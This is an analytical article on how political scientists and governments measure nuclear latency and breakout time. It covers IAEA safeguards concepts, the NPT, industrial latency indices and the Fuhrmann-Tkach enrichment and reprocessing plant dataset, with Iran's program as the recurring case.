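# Measuring nuclear latency and estimating breakout time

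## What nuclear latency and breakout time measure

Nuclear latency is how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could build one with its present technology. Breakout time is the time a state would need for one part of that work, producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a single bomb. Political scientists use latency to compare countries and to study whether the ability to build a bomb changes how a country and its rivals behave. Governments and arms-control groups use breakout time mainly for Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, withdrew its inspectors from Iran after American and Israeli airstrikes in June 2025, and the status of Iran's program has been unclear since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

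### Materials, inspections and the treaty

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2023*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes how states make both. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers usually want over 90 percent because higher enrichment allows a smaller explosive.

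Engineers express the output of an enrichment plant in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort it takes to split uranium into a richer part and a poorer one. Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, had a capacity of about 27,000 SWU a year in November 2023. The Almelo plant in the Netherlands has a capacity of 5.1 million SWU a year, nearly two hundred times as much, but nobody publishes warnings about Dutch breakout time.

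Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. An ENR plant is an enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90 percent of the isotope plutonium-239, but Friess and colleagues note that the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel, at 50 to 60 percent, would work even in a first-generation bomb. A state that has the material must still turn it into a usable weapon, a step called weaponization. For a uranium bomb, this includes casting and machining the metal core and building the explosive shell that compresses it.

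The usual measure of how much material one bomb requires is the significant quantity, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its *Safeguards Glossary* as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent or 42 kg enriched to 60 percent. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

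According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group submitted the number to the IAEA in 1977 as a provisional guideline for planning inspections. It is a convention, and a particular bomb design could need more or less material.

Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and accounting of nuclear material. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, inspectors look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. The agency offers "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. It also hopes the risk of early detection will deter states, so its planners set the frequency of inspections partly by "detection time", an estimate of how long inspectors have to notice a step toward a bomb.

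The legal framework is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose text appears on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and in Article III they accept safeguards. Article IV preserves their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which many governments read as a right to enrich uranium. Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, provided it gives the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events.

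A state can therefore build an enrichment plant lawfully, operate it under inspection for years, and then withdraw on three months' notice. How useful this notice is to other states depends on how far along the state already is. If it still needs four years to build a weapon, the notice gives early warning. If it can produce the material in a week, it could do so long before the notice expires.

### Self-sufficiency, latency and hedging

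In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the agency's members that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, "if they have the required fissile material". That condition was soon dropped as the claim was repeated. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) traces the remark through later documents. An Austrian government statement changed "know-how" to "technical capability", and Greenpeace announced in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

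Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thinks that such claims conflate two properties of a state: self-sufficiency, or how independent a long-term weapons program could be of foreign help, and latency, or how quickly the state could develop a weapon from its current position. A country with uranium mines, a chemical industry and plenty of physicists, but no ENR plant or large reactor, might eventually build a bomb entirely on its own. A country that bought a working enrichment plant abroad and could not replace a broken centrifuge would have little self-sufficiency but might be only months from a bomb.

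The argument for considering self-sufficiency is that it affects whether export controls can work. Sagan quotes Richard Stoll, a political scientist who counted 48 capable states in 1992, as arguing that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to deny nuclear weapons to a state that can supply itself. Sagan grants that the idea may help in judging what a state could do over a long period. But he objects that no state has ever built the bomb without outside help, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which both drew on German scientists. He also holds that any assessment of what a state could do soon has to start with fissile material, since a state that cannot make it cannot build its own bomb, however many engineers it employs. That seems right for judging speed, and it is why enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plants are so prominent in the later measures.

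Neither latency nor breakout time measures whether a state wants nuclear weapons. Hedging does involve intent, because a hedging state deliberately keeps the option to build nuclear weapons without building them. The same centrifuge hall can serve a hedging state or an electricity company. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary by Alvin Chew from a Singapore school of international studies, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as latent states with no intention of developing weapons.

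Japan has a large stock of separated plutonium, but the size of the stock does not show whether Japan intends to build weapons. Friess and colleagues put the stock at 45.1 tonnes at the end of 2022, of which 9.2 tonnes were in Japan under safeguards. At the IAEA's 8 kg per significant quantity, the domestic stock alone comes to about 1,150 significant quantities. When IAEA staff map the technical paths by which a state could acquire bomb material, they make no judgement about whether the state means to take one. A state may also have no settled intention. Sagan uses Itty Abraham's term "nuclear ambivalence" for governments whose leaders are undecided or divided.

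Iran is the clearest recent case of a state trying to benefit from its nearness to a bomb. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), Iranian leaders tried to exploit this position during the regional war of 2023 to 2025, and took visible steps to improve their ability to make weapons-grade uranium. The article concludes that the program ended up undermining Iranian security. The visibility of those steps matters because a government that hedges for leverage wants its rivals to know that its breakout time has shortened.

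### Comparing states and timing one program

Researchers measure nuclear latency in two ways. Some give every state a score based on indicators such as its industries, reactors, and enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plants, then compare states or follow one over decades. Others estimate how many weeks, months or years a single program would need to reach a given goal.

The two kinds of measure suit different users. A scholar who wants to know whether latent states are more likely to build weapons, or to get their way in disputes, needs a value for most countries in most years since 1945. Nobody has centrifuge counts for all of those, so the scholar uses the data that exist, and Sagan complains that easily available stand-ins too often replace the quantities of real interest. The resulting scores rank countries but have no unit, so a score of six rather than three does not mean that a country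 would need half the time to build a weapon.

Time estimates use units that negotiators can work with. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks with Iran. But the analyst needs to know the country's stockpile and machines, and the estimate holds only for that country at one date. Sagan doubts that any general measure of latency is possible.

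### The four parts of a time estimate

An estimate that a state is "a year away" depends on a starting point, an end point, a rate of work and an assumption about secrecy, whether or not these are stated.

The IAEA's "conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal components of a bomb, and it depends heavily on the starting material. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure oxides and similar compounds, one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235.

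Sagan uses Japan to illustrate how estimates depend on the end point. Outside observers often say that Japan could have nuclear weapons in six months to a year. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, an internal Japanese government study reportedly put the time at three to five years. That estimate included the time to build a breeder reactor, expand a reprocessing plant and produce a prototype warhead small enough for a missile, a far more demanding goal than a single crude device.

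The rate of work depends on equipment and urgency. In an enrichment program, it depends on the capacity of the centrifuges and the amount and enrichment of the uranium that operators feed into them. Urgency is harder to measure. Robert Harney and colleagues, whose 2006 study Sagan reviews, broke a first uranium weapons project into 196 tasks and found that six weapons would take about 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks in a crash program, a difference of a year and a half due entirely to urgency.

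A state might make its fissile material at undeclared sites, which specialists often call "sneakout". It might also do much of the weapon work secretly beforehand, so that little remains once the material is ready. American estimates under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal that limited Iran's program, covered only declared plants, which negotiators could limit and inspectors could watch. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Washington at the same time considered Iran more likely to use covert plants.

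| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Rate of work | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA conversion time, 1–3 weeks | Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | Finished metal components, before assembly | All plants exist; staff have tested the processes | Non-nuclear parts are ready before the count starts |
| Iran under the 2015 deal, at least 1 year | Up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67% | Weapons-grade uranium for one weapon | Centrifuges within the deal's limits | Declared plants only |
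| Harney's crash program, as Sagan reports it, 260 weeks | 120 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium concentrate) | Six weapons | Crash pace, based on American experience | No covert head start |

### Two quantities under one name

Much of the confusion about breakout time is over what marks its end. The Congressional Research Service uses "breakout" for the production of enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and treats weaponization separately. Chew defines breakout time the same way, as the time to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, but two paragraphs later writes of "the breakout time to produce a nuclear weapon". Journalists often use the term to cover both enrichment and weaponization.

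In 2015, confusing the time needed to make the material with the time needed to build a weapon made little difference. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need at least a year to make the material. They also estimated about a year for weaponization and assumed that Iran could do both at once, so the time to a finished weapon was also about a year. The total time equals the longer task if the two overlap completely, and the sum of both if one has to wait for the other. Real programs fall somewhere in between, because some weaponization work can start early but a uranium core can't be machined until the uranium has been produced.

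By 2022, estimates of Iran's breakout time had become much shorter than estimates of its weaponization time. American officials then thought that Iran could produce one weapon's worth of uranium in as little as a week, but still estimated that weaponization would take about a year. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, estimates that before June 2025 Iran could have produced material for several bombs within a week and likely could have built warheads within six months.

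News reports from May 2026 show how breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, can be confused with the time needed to build a finished weapon. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* cites unnamed sources on American intelligence estimates of the time to a finished bomb, which was three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. Israel National News' *US report* gives the same nine months to a year but calls it "breakout time". Comparing that figure with the Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 estimate of "probably less than one week" to produce the material would suggest that the strikes had lengthened breakout time about fortyfold or more. The estimated time to a finished weapon roughly doubled or tripled.

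From here on, breakout time means only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Estimates of the time needed to build a finished weapon are labeled as such, whatever term the source uses.

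## Latency indices built from industrial indicators

Researchers who wanted a latency score for every country started with statistics that governments already published, such as output of steel, acid and electricity. They reasoned that a country with enough of the right ordinary industry could support a bomb program. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Meyer asked whether a country that gains the technical means to make nuclear weapons must eventually make them. To answer, he needed a list of capable countries that included those without weapons. He found that political and military factors, rather than a "technological imperative", explained past decisions.

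### From ten indicators to seven

Meyer worked out what a simple, low-technology weapons program would need and chose ten indicators of whether a country could supply it. They covered mining, uranium deposits, metallurgists, steel, construction workers, chemical engineers, nitric acid, electricity, nuclear scientists and engineers, and specialists in explosives and electronics. He had no direct measure of the number or quality of a country's specialists, so he used stand-ins. He counted a country as having nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and as having explosives and electronics specialists if it made cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and television sets. By these rules, 34 states had the latent capability to build nuclear weapons in 1982.

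Using these indicators as proxies makes some sense. An implosion bomb needs circuits that fire many explosive charges at almost the same instant, and a country with an electronics industry is more likely to have people who can design such circuits. But a country that assembled imported car kits and made cheap radios received the same credit as West Germany.

Richard Stoll extended Meyer's data to 1992 and counted 48 capable states, 14 more than Meyer. According to Sagan, Stoll also changed a rule without making the change plain. Meyer had required uranium deposits inside the country, but Stoll assumed any state could buy uranium, so a country with the necessary industry could qualify without its own deposits. Some of the increase may instead come from ten years of industrial growth, but the two totals alone don't show how much.

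Stoll's assumption also fits badly with his own definition, under which a latent state can support "a wholly indigenous weapons program", because a state that has to import its uranium can't do that. The uranium that reactor operators routinely buy is natural or low-enriched, so a buyer would still need an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, to get fissile material from it.

Jo and Gartzke (2007) needed a capability score for a statistical study of why states start weapons programs and why some go on to possess weapons. They cut the list to seven indicators and extended coverage from Stoll's 68 countries to 192, for the years 1939 to 2002. The table follows Sagan's comparison of the three schemes and takes the date of Stoll's uranium rule from Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006).

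| What the indicator represents | Meyer | Stoll | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits | Available to every state from 1970 | Known deposits, or uranium already produced |
| Metallurgists | Crude steel output | As Meyer | Crude steel or aluminum output |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulfuric acid output | As Meyer | As Meyer |
| Nitric acid capacity | Acid and nitrogen fertilizer output | As Meyer | As Meyer |
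| Nuclear engineers, physicists, chemists | Three research-reactor years | As Meyer | As Meyer |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | Car manufacture, or car assembly plus radios or TVs | As Meyer | Car manufacture or assembly, plus radios or TVs |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts of capacity | As Meyer | 200 megawatts, or output equal to 50,000 tonnes of oil |
| Mining | Share of workforce in mining | As Meyer | None |
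| Steel | Crude steel output | As Meyer | None |
| Construction workers | Steel and cement output | As Meyer | None |
| Result | 34 capable states in 1982 | 48 capable states in 1992 | A score from 0 to 7 for each country and year |

Jo and Gartzke explain that they dropped three indicators because nearly every country could meet them. Their list of the three differs from Sagan's. Both lists include mining, and cement output in one roughly corresponds to construction workers in the other. But Sagan's third indicator is steel, while the third in Jo and Gartzke's codebook is coal coking or petroleum distilling, which Meyer used as a proxy for the ability to make nuclear-grade graphite, a material used in some plutonium-producing reactors. If Sagan's list is right, three of Meyer's ten indicators depended on crude steel, so a country without a steel mill failed all three.

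Dropping the three indicators made little difference to the scores. The new index correlates at 0.987 with Meyer's and at 0.910 with Stoll's. That agreement is weak evidence that any of them measures latency accurately, because all three indices rely largely on the same kinds of production data.

### Scoring North Korea

Jo and Gartzke's index scores a country one or zero on each indicator. They considered measuring quantities but saw no clear way to decide how much steel or electricity is enough. They published two versions of the total. In one, a country that has ever met an indicator keeps the point after production stops, on the view that it keeps the technology. In the other, the country must still be producing to get the point.

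For 2001, Sagan reports that North Korea failed three of the seven tests, which means that it passed the other four:

1. Uranium: North Korea has known deposits, so it gets a point.
2. Metallurgists: it produces steel, so it gets a second point.
3. Chemical engineers: the data credit it with neither nitric nor sulfuric acid output, so it gets nothing.
4. Nitric acid capacity: it gets nothing here either, because this test also depends on the acid and fertilizer figures.
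5. Electronics and explosives specialists: it does not meet the test on vehicles and radios or televisions, so it gets nothing.
6. Nuclear engineers: its reactor at Yongbyon had been running since the 1980s, well over three years, which gives a third point.
7. Electricity: it has at least 200 megawatts of capacity, which gives a fourth.

The total is four out of seven. Stoll's rules also left North Korea off the list of capable states in 1992, although it had removed plutonium-bearing fuel from the Yongbyon reactor between 1989 and 1991.

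North Korea's activities contradict all three zeros. By 2001 it had separated plutonium from the Yongbyon fuel. Reprocessing normally starts by dissolving the fuel in nitric acid, so it must have had the acid and chemists who could work with it. It was also a major exporter of long-range missiles, which is hard to explain if it had no specialists in electronics or explosives. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

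Trinidad and Tobago lacked uranium and had never had a research reactor, but it passed the other five tests and scored one point more than North Korea. South Africa also scored five, failing only the two tests that depend on acid. It had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them, and in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium under safeguards. Egypt, with two research reactors, ranked above South Africa. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the maximum score of seven in 2001, though none of them had a nuclear power plant, an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant.

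### Why the scores misplace countries

A single gap in the records can lower a country's score by two points, because the chemical-engineer and nitric-acid tests in Sagan's table both require acid output. South Africa failed only these two tests, and North Korea failed these and the test for electronics and explosives specialists. Jo and Gartzke took their production figures from the UN's *Statistical Yearbook*. If they scored missing entries as zero, a country that did not report its acid output would have appeared to have no chemical industry. That is a guess, but it is more likely than South Africa having enriched uranium for six bombs without chemical engineers.

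The same overlap can raise a country's score. Under Jo and Gartzke's uranium rule, as Sagan describes it, a state qualifies if it has acquired uranium for a research or power reactor. One small research reactor, bought abroad with its fuel, can earn two of the seven points after three years. Yet many research reactors are too small to produce a useful amount of plutonium. Jo and Gartzke consider reactor size elsewhere in their codebook. They do not code Egypt as having a weapons program in the 1950s and 1960s because it never acquired the large reactors needed to make plutonium, and they do not count small research reactors as evidence of a program.

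Adding the points also treats every indicator as interchangeable, so a television factory can make up for a missing reactor. Stoll called all ten of his criteria "necessary conditions", which implies multiplying the indicators instead, so that one zero makes the whole score zero. Multiplying would not fix the index, because North Korea, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago would all score zero, while Colombia and Peru would score one and count as capable. Later researchers used a statistical model to weight the indicators, which addresses the equal weights but not what the indicators measure.

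None of the three schemes measures whether a country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and Sagan's complaint about easily available stand-ins applies most strongly here. He adds that Jo and Gartzke's model allows a state to be latent, or even to have built weapons, without the necessary material. The scale also has a maximum of seven, so Japan, which had a working reprocessing capability and tonnes of separated plutonium, could not score higher than Colombia.

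A defender of the index could reply that these are a few hand-picked countries among the dataset's 8,278 yearly country records. An index can misjudge some countries and still be informative on average, and Jo and Gartzke say that building the score in other ways did not substantively change their results. *Datasets*, Gartzke's data page, describes the composite measure as suitable for forecasting proliferation. This defense would be stronger if the errors were spread evenly, but North Korea and South Africa are two of only ten countries that have ever built nuclear weapons, and a proliferation forecast has to be right about that small group. Still, the scores Sagan criticizes are mostly for 2001, and they don't show how the index rated South Africa when it was building its bombs.

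### What researchers concluded about the treaty

Stoll's total became evidence in an argument about whether controls on nuclear technology work. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans argues that dozens of states have long been able to acquire nuclear weapons, and he attributes the small number that have done so to how leaders conceive of national identity, not to outside constraints. He used Stoll's data to show what he called a "yawning gap" between technical potential and actual arsenals. In a 2006 article, he put the share of capable states that had built the bomb at about one-fifth, which is roughly what Stoll's total implies (nine nuclear-armed states out of 48, or 19 percent).

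Hymans therefore argued that export controls were losing their usefulness. Leaders determined to get the bomb could probably still find the materials, though more slowly, and those who did not want it would resent tighter rules and resist the whole nonproliferation regime. He wanted to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but stop adding restrictions on supply.

This argument depends on the number of capable states. If a state is capable only when it can make fissile material, the group is much smaller, and many countries have no bomb partly because they could not build one soon. Export controls on enrichment and reprocessing equipment could then keep some countries from gaining that ability. Hymans's claim about resentment still holds under this narrower definition, because it concerns how governments react to rules, not how many could build a bomb. His account of leaders' identities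 also does not need 48 capable states. Argentina and Australia are his two cases of restraint, and Argentina had secretly begun building an enrichment plant in 1978.

Jo and Gartzke found that states with higher capability scores were more likely to start weapons programs, and that the spread of technology outweighed the NPT's restraining effect. They called enthusiasm for the treaty among opponents of proliferation "misplaced". Two of their coding choices weaken their conclusion about the treaty.

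The more serious concerns how they measured the spread of nuclear knowledge. Having no direct data, they used the natural logarithm of the number of years since 1938:

diffusion = ln(year − 1938)

The logged diffusion measure is 3.40 in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, and 4.14 in 2001. It is the same for every country and would be the same if the treaty had never existed. Any influence on proliferation that changed steadily over time could produce the same statistical result. Jo and Gartzke also suggested that the NPT may have helped to quicken the pace of diffusion, but the measure can't show this because it rises by less each year, by about 0.034 between 1967 and 1968 and about 0.016 between 2000 and 2001.

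The way they dated weapons programs may also have created some of the link between capability and starting a program. If a government never declared a program, they dated its start to the year its nuclear activities visibly increased, and they counted buying a reactor as such an activity unless it was a small one for basic research. They dated Iraq's program to 1973, for instance, because Iraq began negotiating for French reactors that year. Reactors and their uranium fuel also count toward a country's capability score, so for some states the same purchases may have both raised the score and marked the start of a program.

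ElBaradei's 2004 figure of 40 countries lies between Meyer's 34 and Stoll's 48, so it seemed to support the high counts when writers repeated it without its condition about fissile material. In October 2006 he warned that the world could end up with another 20 or 30 "virtual nuclear weapon States", able to build weapons in a very short time, if countries kept acquiring their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Several writers also dropped this condition and reported that 20 or 30 such states already existed.

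Sagan concludes that the treaty has not produced a world in which dozens of unarmed states could quickly build a bomb. The evidence supports him, but it doesn't show that the treaty is the reason, because countries that never wanted nuclear weapons had little reason to refuse to sign. In his later review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan judges that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to acquiring weapons.

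### What an industrial score can still measure

These indices are better suited to measuring self-sufficiency than latency. A government can build an enrichment plant in ten or twenty years, but doing so is much harder without electricity, metalworking and a chemical industry. A historian comparing Brazil in 1950 with Brazil in 1980 can learn something from the change in its score. Jo and Gartzke's index also covers nearly every country in every year from 1939 to 2002, and anyone can check how they assigned the points.

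The choice between the two versions of the total matters even for measuring long-run capacity. One version lets a country keep its points after production stops, which assumes that skills and equipment last indefinitely. The other removes the points at once, as if a country lost the ability to make steel in the year its last mill closed. Neither assumption is realistic, so users have to decide which error does less harm.

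An industrial score is of little use for judging how soon a state could build a bomb. A country with a score of seven may have no way to make fissile material, while one with a score of four may already have separated plutonium. Researchers who wanted to estimate how soon a state could build one turned to counting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

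## The Nuclear Latency dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants

Sagan's main criticism of the industrial indices was that none of them recorded whether a country could enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) addressed this with the Nuclear Latency dataset, a list of every enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) plant they could find worldwide from 1939 to 2012. Like Sagan, they treated the ability to make fissile material as the most important part of latency.

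### How they found the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach began their search with the 69 countries that had built at least one research reactor, because they thought a country without one was very unlikely to build an ENR plant. This requirement is low enough to include Jamaica, but it excludes Trinidad and Tobago, which scored higher than North Korea on Jo and Gartzke's index. Older indices counted a research reactor toward a country's score, whereas Fuhrmann and Tkach used it only to decide which countries to search.

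They then searched open sources country by country, including trade journals such as *Nucleonics Week* and the IAEA's database of fuel-cycle plants, which leaves out many military ones. They included a plant if at least two independent sources confirmed that it existed, and most had five or more. To rule out a country, they looked for at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued enrichment or reprocessing. They ruled out 38 countries, which left 31.

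Each row of the dataset is a plant, so a country can have many rows. The dataset includes a plant once construction starts, even if it never operates, though most of the plants listed were eventually finished. Two technologies at one site count as two plants. For example, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation have separate rows at the US site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A plant that moves also counts twice, so Iran has one row for the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran and another for Natanz, where it moved its enrichment work in the early 2000s.

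These rules suit research on which technologies a state has tried, but they make the number of plants a poor guide to output. Seven countries built ten or more: China, France, India, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran, the only one of the seven without nuclear weapons, has more plants than the Netherlands but far less enrichment capacity.

### What each row records

| Variable | How Fuhrmann and Tkach code it |
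|---|---|
| Dates | Years when construction and operation began and ended |
| Size class | Laboratory, pilot or commercial |
| Technology | Reprocessing, or one of seven enrichment methods |
| Military use | Yes if sources tie the plant to a weapons program, if it made or was meant to make bomb material, or if the military helped to build or run it |
| Secrecy | Yes if work began without the outside world knowing |
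| Safeguards | IAEA and regional safeguards, in separate columns |
| Foreign help | Yes if another state approved the transfer of key parts or technology; supplying uranium does not count |
| Joint ownership | Yes if more than one country, or a conglomerate, owns the plant |

The size classes come from the IAEA and describe a plant's purpose more than its output. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), a Duke University honors thesis that used the dataset, quotes the agency's definitions. A laboratory plant is used to test whether a process works, a pilot plant is the forerunner of an industrial one, and a commercial plant runs at industrial scale. Laboratory plants are hard to distinguish from ordinary research, so the dataset flags sites where Fuhrmann and Tkach were unsure whether any enrichment or reprocessing took place.

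Some codes depend on a political judgment. Fuhrmann and Tkach's example of foreign help is the centrifuge parts that Iran received from Pakistan through the network of the Pakistani centrifuge expert A. Q. Khan. Since they count only transfers that a state approved, they are treating the network as having the Pakistani government's approval. A researcher who thinks that Khan acted on his own would code the plant differently.

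Fuhrmann and Tkach take the safeguards column from the IAEA's list of plants under safeguards, but the agency does not usually inspect some of these plants, such as the American ones, because its budget is too small.

### What they found

The 2015 paper reports 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. About 40 percent of the plants were laboratory scale, and the rest were split evenly between pilot and commercial scale. Roughly 60 percent had military uses, and Russia and the United States built nearly 40 percent of those. Twenty-two countries built at least one plant with a military purpose, 21 built at least one in secret, and 27 had foreign help with at least one. By the end of 2012, about half of the plants were under safeguards.

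The total of 31 covers every country that has ever had a plant, so it is not comparable with Meyer's or Stoll's total, each of which describes a single year. The number of countries with a working plant in a given year is a closer match. It peaked in 1987, when 22 countries, including those that already had nuclear weapons, operated 99 plants. The number of countries had been fairly steady since the early 1970s. The number of plants fell sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, because Moscow and Washington dismantled much of their weapons industries.

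Fuhrmann and Tkach also used the data to test whether states start fewer military disputes with latent states. For that test, they treated a state without nuclear weapons as latent if it had any ENR plant in operation, a rule they call lenient.

### A lenient list and a strict one

The lenient rule puts a country with one small laboratory in the same group as Japan, while a stricter rule leaves out laboratory plants. The table shows the results of both rules for the first five countries alphabetically in version 1.2 of the dataset, and for Yugoslavia, which Fuhrmann and Tkach use as their example of a state some researchers might want to exclude.

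| Country | Plants | Latent if any plant counts | Latent if laboratory plants don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | One laboratory reprocessing plant | From 1992 | Never |
| Argentina | A laboratory reprocessing plant, a pilot enrichment plant, and two more pilot plants with no recorded operation | 1968–1973 and 1987–1994 | 1987–1994 |
| Australia | Two laboratory enrichment plants, one using centrifuges and one using lasers | 1972–1983 and 1992–2007 | Never |
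| Belgium | One pilot reprocessing plant | Until 1974 | Until 1974 |
| Brazil | Several, from laboratory to commercial scale | Yes | Yes |
| Yugoslavia | Laboratory reprocessing only | Yes | Never |

Algeria, Australia and Yugoslavia drop out, and Argentina loses its first six years, so the choice of rule affects a study's dates as well as its list of countries. Neither rule counts Argentina as latent between 1974 and 1986, although it spent the last eight of those years secretly building the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

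Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) separates partial from full latency. A state with partial latency can make gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, while a state with full latency can make enough for at least one bomb. Sverre Lodgaard of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs reports the totals in a review: 13 countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency, and another ten built weapons.

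Under the lenient rule, ten of 33 countries, or 30 percent, built the bomb. Excluding the 13 partial cases leaves 20 countries able to make a bomb's worth of material. Half of these built the bomb, compared with the share of about one-fifth on which Hymans based his "yawning gap." Some of that increase is unsurprising because governments that wanted weapons built plants to get them. The split by output also differs a little from the split by size class, since a heavily used laboratory could in principle accumulate enough material for a bomb. American officials worried about this possibility in the late 1970s, when Italy sold Iraq a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility.

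The strict rule can also exclude cases that matter. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if attacked. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book, presents this as an attempt to gain influence from a nuclear program that included a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. A study of why leaders make such threats needs to include Yugoslavia, though a study of which states could build a bomb within a year or so probably does not.

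Whether laboratory plants count also changes a study's sample. McKinney asked whether a country is more likely to become latent if its neighbors are, and removed countries from the sample after they first became latent. This left 6,464 country-years when laboratory plants counted and 6,701 when they did not, because fewer countries qualified as latent without laboratory plants. Countries were more likely to become latent if a neighbor had a commercial plant, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

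Counting only commercial plants would be stricter still, and it would miss Israel and North Korea, which both made enough material for bombs without one. A definition by Nelson and Sprecher (2010), which Fuhrmann and Tkach review, comes close to this by counting only states without nuclear weapons that can make nuclear fuel in large-scale plants. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands qualify. South Africa does not, although it could make bomb material on a smaller scale. The definition also describes a single date, so it can't be used to track a country over time.

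Canada's place among the five is hard to explain if the aim is to find states that can make fissile material. WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, an online list of plants and their capacities, includes large factories for heavy-water reactor fuel in Canada but no enrichment plant there. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, so a country can make their fuel in bulk without enriching uranium.

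### Versions, and the years since 2012

Version 1.2 of the dataset, which researchers now use, has 253 rows, 12 more than the 241 plants in the 2015 article. Its codebook is dated December 2015. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), the copy in the Wolfram Data Repository, also has 253 rows. The extra rows could be newly discovered plants or old sites that were split into two entries, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone. A study that uses the data should therefore name its version.

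Copies of the dataset can introduce new errors. *data-raw/nl_1.2.R*, a script that prepares version 1.2 for the programming language R, converts both the "no" and the "yes" codes for regional safeguards to "false". The resulting column makes it look as if no plant had ever been under regional safeguards, but Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency both run such systems. The IAEA column is unaffected.

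The number of countries varies as well. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 countries that have had an operating enrichment or reprocessing capability. Ten built weapons, and 17 others had a weapons program at some point. The remaining five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) only ever had energy programs. In a December 2024 talk about his book, Fuhrmann gave totals of 33 countries and about 250 sites. A difference of one or two countries hardly affects the broad picture, but it could matter in a statistical study that depends on a few unusual cases.

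Fuhrmann described the book's data as new. He had gathered them over many years with engineers at Texas A&M and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. But coverage still seems to stop at 2012. Lodgaard gives the book's period as 1939 to 2012, as does SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), which summarizes a talk Fuhrmann gave to a US Defense Department research program in May 2025.

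The missing years matter most for Iran, because they include the 2015 deal, the growth of its program after the deal broke down, and the strikes of June 2025. The dataset also misses ordinary closures. The enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, for example, closed in May 2013, a few months after the data end, according to the WISE Uranium Project. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed to gain influence from latency, partly because all three can make fissile material. Checking that claim requires a current list of plants, such as the WISE list, which includes large enrichment plants in all three countries.

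### Secret plants, capacity and time

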